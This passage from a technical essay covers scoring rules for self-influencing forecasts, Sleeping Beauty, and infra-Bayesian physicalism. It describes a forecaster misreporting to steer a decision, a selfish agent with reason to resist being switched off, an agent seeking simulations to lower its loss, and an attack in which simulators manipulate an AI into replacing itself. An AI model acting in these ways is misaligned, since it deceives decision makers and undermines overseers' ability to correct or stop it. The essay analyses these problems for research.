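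They also limit how inaccurate the best report can be. Suppose that raising the report by one percentage point changes the probability of a yes/no event by at most α points, where α is below 1. Under the Brier score, the best report is then at most α/2 away from the probability it produces and at most α/(2(1 − α)) away from the fixed point. For the petrol station α is 0.4, so the limits are 0.2 and 1/3, and the forecast of 0 reaches both. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, in which the average distance between the best report and the resulting distribution was 0.10. Because the cases were random, this average provides little evidence about how inaccurate real forecasts would be.

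### Retraining until the forecast comes true

One repair is to choose each report as if the probability were fixed, observe what happens, and repeat. If the forecaster starts by reporting 0%, the station runs out 20% of the time. She then reports 20%, and the frequency rises to 28%, then to 31.2% in the next round, approaching 1/3. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when its own effects on the data are included, like the report of 0%.

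They prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough compared with the influence of the predictions. For a single Brier-scored probability, α below 1 is sufficient. Without such a condition, a stable point may not exist. Suppose the station never runs out when the report is 50% or more, because the council sends a tanker, and always runs out otherwise. Retraining then alternates between reports of 0% and 100%, and no report matches the probability that results from it.

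*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can even have the highest loss of all. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that the probability was 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining would lead to a report of 50% with an expected score of 0.25. Reports of 0% and 100% would both score 0.2.

How much this matters depends on what the loss is for. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges an applicant more interest because it expects her to default, which makes default more likely. If the loss measures the money the bank loses, a stable model that maximises it is a bad result. The newspaper's Brier score doesn't measure harm to anyone. It is 0.25 only because the event is hard to predict, and drivers gain nothing from a false assurance that lowers the score. A stable point is therefore the better target when the only purpose of the loss is to elicit honest forecasts.

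Ordinary training also tends towards stability. If it treats the frequency f as fixed, the slope of the expected score is 2(p − f), which pushes the report towards 1/3. Including the report's influence makes the slope 0.4p, which pushes the report towards 0. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other ways a model could come to exploit its influence. The model might search through possible reports for the one with the best expected score, or competition between companies might favour the models that score best.

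There may also be several honest reports. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run would be accurate if it were 10%, 60% or 90%. Reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, even though the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. Retraining moves any starting report below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and raises the question of whether such a predictor is valuable.

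### Forecasts conditional on the response

Boeken and colleagues recommend predicting what will happen given how people respond. In the tanker example, a forecaster can say that the station will certainly run out without a tanker and certainly won't with one. Both statements are true whatever she reports, because her report affects the station only through the council's decision. If drivers also read the report and filled up early, the truth of her statements could again depend on what she reported.

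Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie, which Boeken and colleagues illustrate with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a charity must choose between two fundraising campaigns, one with a 50% chance of reaching its target and the other with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the charity chooses the better campaign and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead gives the better campaign a 20% chance, the charity runs the other one and her expected score improves to 0.19, since lower scores are better. Nobody can check the false forecast because the charity never runs that campaign. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how decision makers respond to forecasts, no ordinary proper scoring rule reliably elicits correct conditional forecasts.

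Two remedies change the payment or the decision:

- The charity can pay the forecaster in proportion to its own utility, so that she too wants it to choose the better campaign. This requires a written utility function, and many false forecasts would lead to the same choice and the same pay. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score to reward accuracy about the chosen campaign. The charity must know how small to make it, because too large a score would bring back the incentive to steer the choice.
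- The charity can choose at random, giving every campaign some chance, and divide the score by the probability of the campaign it ran. Every forecast then faces a possible test. But the charity must sometimes run a campaign it expects to fail, and Hudson doubts that people can commit themselves to options that are bad enough.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Other repairs act on the entropy term directly. Boeken and colleagues estimate the divergence between the forecast and the truth and score only that. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same report p in two similar towns, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the station in that town runs out and 0 if it doesn't. Their estimator then simplifies to the product of the two errors:

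(y₁ − p) × (y₂ − p)

If the outcomes are independent, the average of this product is (f(p) − p)². It is 0.04 for a report of 0 and zero for a report of 1/3, so the honest report is again the best one. The method needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't be used for a single election. Outcomes in similar towns may not be independent. If a refinery strike empties both stations or neither, the two errors are always equal and their product is the Brier score.

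Hudson instead proposes competition between forecasters, each of whom receives her own score minus her rival's. The unpredictability of the event affects both scores equally, so it cancels. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two reports, a and b. The expected difference between the two Brier scores is

(0.6a² − 0.4a) − (0.6b² − 0.4b)

The forecaster who chooses a can change only the first bracket, which is lowest at a = 1/3 whatever her rival says.

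Hudson's theorem shows that with this kind of competition between conditional forecasts, a decision maker can always find her preferred option, for example by believing the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. Hudson also proves that no other scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this. The proofs assume that the forecasters share the same information, and establish only a weak incentive for honesty about rejected options.

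Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training took account of a model's influence on the choice of action. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate about actions in general. Models trained in competition did not show this pattern, and they led to better choices. This supports the theory, but the simulation is much simpler than most real decisions.

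For yes/no events, one forecaster and one outcome can be enough to make the best report nearly accurate if the scoring rule weights errors very unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for a small error near p grows exponentially with p. With a weight of exp(20p), the best report for the petrol station is 36.7%, and the station then runs out 34.7% of the time. But the same small error is penalized about nine million times as heavily near 90% as near 10%, so a model trained on this loss might learn little about low probabilities. They prove that any rule that guarantees near-accuracy has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes/no forecasts and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation within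 that model.

### Scoring one belief at several wakings

Counting the same belief more than once causes problems even when the belief has no effect on the event. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. They put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking, then toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that she should then give heads a probability of 1/3, while David Lewis argued for 1/2.

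Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, look for the answer by minimising Beauty's expected Brier score. Let q be the probability she gives to heads at every waking. A heads run contains one waking, with a score of (1 − q)². A tails run contains two, each with a score of q². If she adds up the scores in each run, the expected total is

½(1 − q)² + ½(2q²)

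The slope of this expression is 3q − 1, so the total is lowest at q = 1/3. If she averages the scores within each run, the expected value is

½(1 − q)² + ½q²

whose slope is 2q − 1, so the average is lowest at q = 1/2.

| Probability given to heads | Expected total score | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Each answer matches a frequency. In 1,000 runs, the coin lands heads in about half, but those runs contain only about 500 of the 1,500 wakings, or a third. A program trained on these records would learn 1/3 if its designer weighted every waking equally and 1/2 if she weighted every run equally.

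*Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result to every strictly proper scoring rule, so replacing the Brier score would not help. The total gives a weight of 1/2 to the loss under heads and a weight of 1 to the loss under tails. Dividing both weights by 1.5 gives 1/3 and 2/3, so the total is proportional to the expected loss of someone who believes that heads has a probability of 1/3. Under a strictly proper rule, her best report is therefore 1/3. With the average, both weights are 1/2, so her best report is 1/2. The scoring rule works as intended in both cases, but the belief it elicits depends on whether Beauty totals or averages her scores.

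### Whether the loss can settle what to believe

Kierland and Monton give an argument for each method. The argument for the total is that Beauty should care about being wrong every time she has an opinion. The argument for the average is that she should care only about the opinion she has now. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the wakings this could be. They find neither argument decisive and conclude that both answers are permissible for people with different aims.

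The argument for the average seems to assume its answer. To calculate the expected inaccuracy of her present opinion, Beauty needs the probability that she is in a heads run, which is what she is trying to find. Averaging within each run sets this probability at 1/2. If she used 1/3 instead, the expected score of her present opinion would be ⅓(1 − q)² + ⅔q², which is lowest at q = 1/3. The argument for the total isn't circular in this way, because Beauty can do the calculation on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the probability of heads is 1/2. But it assumes that being wrong twice is twice as bad as being wrong once, which probability theory doesn't imply.

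Averaging also conflicts with Bayes' theorem. It gives a probability of 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each tails waking. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of heads to 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3, which was Lewis's answer. But once she knows the day, each run contains only one opinion to score, and the expected score is lowest at 1/2. Kierland and Monton accept 1/2 and conclude that conditionalisation is sometimes the wrong rule for beliefs about one's own place in time. Starting from 1/3 avoids this conflict, because Beauty gives 1/3 to each of the three wakings and moves to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. But she then has to explain why her probability fell from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, when she knew in advance that she would wake.

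For copies, Kierland and Monton do prefer averaging inaccuracy to totalling it. In their Duplicating Beauty case, God tosses a coin and creates an exact duplicate of Beauty if it lands tails. The arithmetic is the same, but the second opinion now belongs to another person. They argue that Beauty shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve someone else's, so she should use the average and give heads a probability of 1/2. They add that totalling over every copy has strange results. If tails produced 999 duplicates, Beauty would give heads a probability of only about one in a thousand. Someone who thought it possible but very unlikely that the world keeps splitting into a billion copies would become almost certain of it within seconds.

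These objections to counting copies as evidence are serious, but they do not show that the total is the wrong loss. Kierland and Monton also suppose that Beauty and any duplicate will suffer pain in proportion to how inaccurate their beliefs are. If Beauty wants to minimize the total pain in the world, she has an ethical reason to arrange on Sunday to hold a belief of 1/3, although Kierland and Monton still think 1/2 is the accurate belief.

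*Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* argues that, even when beliefs are scored by average accuracy, another belief dominates the answer of 1/2, while none dominates 1/3. This conclusion depends on accepting a dominance axiom as well as the scoring rule. One could also hold that accuracy and evidence conflict, because the most accurate plan is to believe 1/2 but the evidence Beauty has on waking supports 1/3.

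Where the wakings have practical consequences, the designer can choose a loss without resolving the dispute. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she gains 60p under heads and loses 80p under tails, an average loss of 10p per run. If only Monday's ticket is valid and she gets a refund for Tuesday's, always buying gains her 10p on average. When both tickets count, somebody who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and remembers that she would buy twice under tails weighs ½ × 60p against ½ × 80p. Somebody who answers 1/3 weighs ⅓ × 60p against ⅔ × 40p. Both ratios are 3 to 4, so both people refuse the ticket, and their choice doesn't reveal which probability they hold.

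## Checking the loss for an agent that is part of the world

The reward for the cleaning robot was a function R(h) of one history, the sequence of the robot's actions and observations. A loss on such a sequence is called a Cartesian loss. It treats the agent as separate from the world, with actions and observations as the only ways the two affect each other. It also assumes one agent with one history. If somebody runs the robot's program on two machines, there are two histories, each with its own loss, and R does not define how to combine them. (Sleeping Beauty's wakings caused the same difficulty for scores on beliefs.) If a lorry crushes the robot on Wednesday, its history ends before it covers the full week that R is meant to score.

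The Cartesian assumption affects an agent's beliefs too. Kosoy explained why in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast. The laws of physics concern particles and fields, so they do not directly predict what a robot's camera will show. A Cartesian agent has to add "bridge rules" that translate the state of the universe into its own observations. These rules are very complicated, so a sensible learner, which favors simple hypotheses, gives less prior probability to a hypothesis that includes them.

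Suppose someone throws a towel over a Cartesian agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, because "all my pixels are black" is a very short description of its observations. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because describing the same event in terms of particles takes an enormous amount of information. A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining why it exists, as evolution does for people.

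In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism. A physicalist agent describes the universe without giving itself a special place, and works out where in that universe its program is running. Its loss depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output.

### Working out which programs are running

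A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel define the bridge transform, a calculation that turns such a hypothesis into a belief about which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from the program would mean a different physical world.

Suppose a lamp is on with probability 90% if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 30% if it outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 60 percentage points, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 60%. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, it would be no evidence that the program is running. "Running" has a broad meaning here. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) points out that the universe computes 7 × 9 both when someone uses a calculator and when 63 objects stand in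 a 7 by 9 grid.

The agent finds itself in the same way. Its program takes a history as input and returns an action. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the world would differ depending on which arm the program raises when its input is "a red room". That hypothesis then predicts that the agent will see a red room.

The number of identical copies doesn't affect this test because, Kosoy argues, nobody can draw a clear line between one copy and two. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two. Copies with different histories count separately because their programs receive different inputs.

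A loss on computations can cover things the agent never observes, as rewards on hidden states were meant to. For example, the loss could be lower if the universe runs the computation that makes up a stranger's happy life. But the designer has to accept that a simulation of a thing is worth as much as the thing itself. Kosoy accepts this and thinks some people may find it liberating. Such a loss suits a designer who cares about people's experiences better than one who needs physical objects, such as paperclips.

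### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian has one, and it chooses the action whose worst-case expected loss over the set is lowest. Suppose the physician with the sore-throat patient knew only that the probability of infection was between 5% and 30%. Not treating would have a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and treating would have a loss of 1, so she would treat.

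One reason for using sets of distributions is that realisability fails for an agent inside the world, because the agent can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself. Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern the agent has considered, while the odd-numbered bits follow none of its hypotheses. A Bayesian agent may fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits, because its bad predictions about the odd bits distort the comparison between hypotheses. A set of distributions can specify the even bits and leave the odd ones open. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than the worst case it planned for.

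The bridge transform also breaks down when the agent's set of beliefs contains a single distribution. To test whether a program is running, the transform moves probability from one output to another and checks whether the result is still in the set. Suppose nothing physical depends on a program, and the agent's only distribution gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each. Moving all the probability to output 1 produces a different distribution, so the transform counts the program as running. It would do the same for practically every program. If the set instead contains a distribution for every probability of output 1 from 0% to 100%, the altered distribution is still in it, and the program can count as not running.

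The agent also needs this openness to choose between policies. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the members of its set in which its own program follows that policy. If it had a single distribution that assigned probability 1 to one policy, it would have nothing left with which to evaluate any other.

A designer can still give ordinary prior probabilities to several hypotheses of this kind. The agent then assumes the worst within each hypothesis and averages across them. The loss therefore has to approximate a standard that is only partly Bayesian.

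### Translating a selfish agent's loss

A selfish agent in this theory is one whose loss depends only on its own experiences. Kosoy and Appel translate its Cartesian loss L into a loss on computations. Call a history complete if it lasts for the whole period that L covers, and experienced if the universe runs the agent's program at every step of it. The translation assumes the worst continuation of each experienced history, and then takes the best history:

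translated loss = min over experienced histories h of (max over complete histories d that continue h of L(d))

| What the universe runs | Worst loss for each copy | Translated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies with complete histories | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One copy that stops early, when its loss could still have been 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The copy that stops early, and a copy with a complete history | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8 |

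The average over the two copies in the first row would be 0.55. Kosoy and Appel can't use the average, because the bridge transform never makes an agent certain that a program is *not* running. A more detailed description of the world could always reveal that it is. An agent that averaged over its copies while assuming the worst would therefore have to allow for hidden copies with terrible histories. If only the best history counts, a hidden copy can't raise the loss, so the worst case is that there are no hidden copies.

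Kosoy and Appel call their formula somewhat arbitrary. One could instead give each copy a reward of 1 minus its loss and add up the rewards. The two copies in the first row would earn 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and another copy could never reduce the total.

### Where the two losses agree

Kosoy and Appel's Corollary 4.3 states when the translation changes nothing. It covers environments that are causal, which means that what happens next may depend on what the agent has done so far but not on what it would have done in other circumstances. If the agent has a computer, the results it expects from that computer must also be consistent with the policy it follows. Under these conditions, every policy has the same expected loss by the translated loss as by the Cartesian one. (If the environment is itself a set of distributions, both figures are worst cases over that set.)

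This is because the universe then runs the agent's program on the history that occurs, and the agent has no grounds to count on any other. With one complete history, there is only one continuation to choose the best from, so the translated loss is L itself. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent gets a history with a loss of 0.2 or one with a loss of 0.9. Both methods give an expected loss of 0.55. The translated loss is 0.2 only if the universe runs the program on both histories.

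A designer who accepts the physicalist standard can therefore use the simpler Cartesian loss in ordinary situations without error. A further corollary extends the agreement to agents that use a computer for other calculations, as long as the results don't depend on the agent's choices.

The conditions rule out cases where the agent or its environment simulates the agent in situations it has not been through. Suppose a casino wants to predict how a robot would behave after winning, so it runs the robot's program on an imaginary win. The simulation covers the whole period and has a loss of 0.2, while the actual robot loses its money and has a loss of 0.9. The Cartesian loss is 0.9, but the translated loss is 0.2, because the selfish agent counts the simulated win among its own experiences. Such an agent could lower its translated loss by getting people to simulate it in pleasant circumstances,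 which its designer did not intend.

Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact and expect that losses which aren't selfish can avoid it, for instance a loss that counts only the copies outside any simulation. They also suggest that a simulation which stops early will often do no harm, since the formula assigns it the worst continuation, which makes it unlikely to be the best history. They have not fully worked out either idea.

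### Memories that may be false

A robot tests two batteries on Monday and uses the result on Tuesday. But somebody could also start its program on Tuesday with a memory of a test that never happened. If both runs happen in the same universe, we have to decide whether a policy is responsible for what the program does with the fabricated memory.

Under the simplest rule, the agent evaluates a policy by assuming that its program follows that policy on every possible input. Suppose a prankster gives a copy of the robot a false memory that favours the worse battery, then installs whichever battery the copy chooses in a hospital. If the program trusts its memory, the loss from the robot's own work falls by 0.3, but the loss at the hospital rises by 0.5. Under this rule, the robot should therefore ignore its memory, so it can't learn anything.

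Kosoy and Appel instead make the agent answerable only for histories it really had. The universe must have run the agent's program at every earlier point in the history, and the program must actually have chosen the actions it remembers. The agent treats whatever its program does with any other memory as an external event. Kosoy told Filan that sleep is not a problem, because the sequence of actions and observations resumes afterwards where it stopped. The agent is also answerable only for histories in which its computer has reported true results.

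This rule makes learning possible in principle, but it doesn't help a robot recognise a false memory, and the hospital still gets the worse battery. A designer who cares about the hospital may reasonably think the robot's policy should take the hospital into account. Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. Their only supporting result is that a policy's evaluation doesn't depend on what it would do in histories it could never produce. Ogren adds that formal guarantees of learning still require an uncorrupted memory.

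### Simulators that try to capture an agent's beliefs

Bridge rules also allow an attack that Kosoy credits to Paul Christiano. In this attack, intelligent beings in a hypothetical universe want to influence ours. They predict that people here will build a powerful AI, and they simulate everything it will observe. They write the results somewhere that is easy to describe in terms of their own physics, such as the spins of certain particles.

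The AI now has two explanations for its observations. Suppose, using invented figures, that the laws of either universe take 1,000 bits to describe, including whatever else is needed to predict the observations. The bridge rules take another 150 bits if the observations come from a camera on Earth, but only 50 if they are read off the simulators' particles. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the AI should favour the simulation by 2^100, or about 10^30, to 1.

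Experience won't correct this belief as long as the simulators predict our world accurately. They need to make only one false prediction, and they can choose when to make it. For example, they could make the AI expect a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with a program they have selected. If the AI complies, no catastrophe follows, but the original AI has already been replaced. Filan notes that the simulators could also threaten disaster if the AI departs at any point from a whole course of action, so the AI would never test the threat. An AI that only makes forecasts could still be vulnerable, because the simulators might choose a forecast with irreversible effects.

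A physicalist agent finds itself by looking for its own program, so it doesn't need the bridge rules. In the example, both explanations then take 1,000 bits and the odds are even. This is still unsafe, because the agent gives the simulation a probability of one half. But the agent could refuse to take an irreversible step unless the step was advisable under all its leading hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel expect that some consensus defence of this kind will work. At odds of 10^30 to 1, the same defence would require the agent to give weight to hypotheses it considers practically impossible.

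Kosoy admits that the scenario sounds absurd at first, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The scenario assumes that the AI penalises long hypotheses in roughly this way, and that the simulators can predict both our world and the AI's design. The argument is a reason to distrust bridge rules, but the size of the advantage depends on description lengths that nobody has measured. Kosoy and Appel have not yet specified a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses. Kosoy also thinks that some Cartesian agents with access to a computer might discover physicalism for themselves, which would reduce the danger.

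### Mistakes that rule out learning by trial

Traps are actions that cause irreversible losses, and Kosoy had to exclude them to prove the theorem on imperceptible rewards. They remain a problem for physicalist agents, even though such an agent can represent its own destruction as an event in the world.

Suppose a robot faces two levers. One opens a gate, after which the loss is 0 every day, and the other wrecks the gate, after which the loss is 1 every day. If the robot pulls neither, the loss is 0.3 a day. If each lever is equally likely to open the gate, pulling one has an expected loss of 0.5 a day, so the best policy is to pull neither. An agent that knew which lever opened the gate would have a loss of 0. The robot's regret is therefore 0.3 a day for as long as it operates, although it has made no mistake given its prior. Planning for the worst case doesn't reduce this regret, because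 either lever might wreck the gate and the robot would still pull neither.

To do better, the robot needs a safe way to find out which lever is right. Kosoy expects a simple guarantee to hold for physicalist agents. If some experiment reveals which universe they are in with almost no loss, their total loss would be about the same as if they had known from the start. For example, if checking the levers' wiring caused a single loss of 0.01, the robot could then open the gate and have no further loss.

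She has since proposed separating learning from action. In a training phase, the agent runs computations on an internal simulator, without access to the outside world, and produces a program that will later control its behaviour. It can safely learn the results of these computations if we ignore any side effects of running them. With enough computing power, it would approach the best plan under its prior about the physical world. The agent doesn't have to fall into traps to learn about them, but its prior must describe them correctly.

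### The objection that more computation is never worse

A physicalist agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, and in the worst case the program is running whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't act on a preference that the program not run. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the loss might as well obey their monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never increases the loss.

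Suppose an agent's only possible experiences are being in a green room, which it likes, and being in a red room, which it hates. Its designer assigns the losses in the second column. More programs might always be running, so the agent acts on the highest loss among all the cases in which at least as much is running.

| Experiences the universe runs | Loss the designer writes | Loss the agent acts on |
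|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Green room only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Red room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer thinks a red room is much worse than no experience, but the agent is indifferent between them. The agent is also indifferent to adding a red room to a green one, although this triples the loss the designer wrote.

For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself never make things worse. This gives the agent a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If an agent's loss covers the whole world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything the agent cares about, and creating another, unconnected world never makes things worse, however much suffering that world contains. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy described the principle to Filan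 as the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

She and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. We may need a separate theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with extra rules that predict which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.
- Something is wrong with the theory. An easy fix is to assume that no more programs are running than the hypothesis requires, but this causes trouble when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world, and they expect it to interfere with learning.
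- No agent can be sure what follows its death, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst possible outcome. Preferences that seem to violate the principle would then reflect unusual beliefs.
- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

The appeal to an afterlife explains too little. A person can prefer death to torture without expecting to survive death, and the appeal doesn't obviously explain why someone would regret that a miserable world exists elsewhere.

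Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that learns a user's loss and applies it in the monotone form would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but they say that something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. The AI might also create several unconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no reason to. They find an exception when an AI serves several users, because it might make a separate world for each, and Alice's world could contain atrocities against a copy of Bob.

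They acknowledge that they may have overlooked some failures. Their argument is also about an AI that has learnt the user's loss, so it does not address the risk that a selfish agent will resist being switched off. That risk is more immediate, since designers may need to stop a system long before it can create worlds.

### Defining the loss on a person's history

Kosoy has proposed a way around the principle for an AI meant to serve a person. The AI treats itself as an ordinary part of the universe, but it singles out its user by requiring each hypothesis to include a rule that translates the physical state of the universe into the user's actions and observations. Those actions must be the ones the user's own "program" would produce. The loss is then a function of the user's history, so it can rank some lives below death.

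This brings back bridge rules, now for the user instead of the AI, so simulators could again capture the AI's beliefs. Kosoy replies that a simulation hypothesis that convinced the AI would also be compelling to the user, so they would not disagree. But both could be wrong, and the AI could still take an irreversible step that the user would regret. The translation also assigns each physical state a single history of the user, so if someone copied the user, the designer would again have to specify whose history counts.

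### A version without monotonicity

Ogren presents a more direct repair, with mathematics by Kosoy. Ogren first defines the beliefs that a physicalist agent may hold about computations. Such a belief must be consistent, and it can't include confidence in the exact result of a computation that the universe doesn't run. Ogren then replaces the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which in effect counts a program as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be. This transform can produce every belief that satisfies the definition, including beliefs that certain programs are not running.

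An agent that uses it can act on the losses in the second column of the table as the designer wrote them. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge by the best-off copy, so if two copies have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, the designer could choose the average, 0.55. The agent can also avoid running a detailed simulation of a suffering person, since it could use rough reasoning to predict that an experience would be unpleasant without calculating exactly how it would feel. Ogren warns that an agent that avoids such simulations too strongly might have difficulty learning.

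The repair resembles the easy fix in Kosoy and Appel's list, and it has the kind of drawback they expected. Under the original transform, narrowing down a hypothesis never adds possibilities. Ogren gives a simple case where the conservative transform breaks this rule. A program has two possible outputs, and the universe has only one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program is not running. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to one output, it becomes certain that the program *is* running, which it had just ruled out. When the agent knows nothing about the output, the original transform leaves open whether the program is running, which seems a better way to represent ignorance.

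Kosoy also thinks that monotonicity still matters for learning, because an agent can find out that a program is running but can't become confident from experience that one isn't. A loss that depends on the absence of some computation may therefore be legitimate but have weaker guarantees.

### What nobody has proved

Neither version comes with a proof that a physicalist agent will learn. Kosoy and Appel had not proved any bounds on an agent's loss when Kosoy spoke to Filan, and in 2025 Ogren still described the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap. Researchers first need a definition of regret that works for an agent that may have many copies or none. Kosoy has since sketched a condition for learning, but hasn't shown that any agent satisfies it.

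Her claim that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree about whether they are in a simulation is also a conjecture. If it were true, an AI and its user could not reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence just because they occupy different positions. This would count substantially in the theory's favour, because the attack by simulators depends on that kind of disagreement.

Physicalism addresses several problems at once, which Ogren takes as evidence that it captures something deep about agents. This is some reason to study the theory, but little reason to rely on a particular loss within it. Researchers have not yet found a list of reasonable properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, and the two existing versions can give different answers on whether a given program is running. Ogren proves Corollary 4.3 for the original transform but proves no counterpart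 for the conservative one. The proof that a Cartesian loss agrees with a physicalist one in ordinary environments therefore applies only to the version in which death is the worst outcome.
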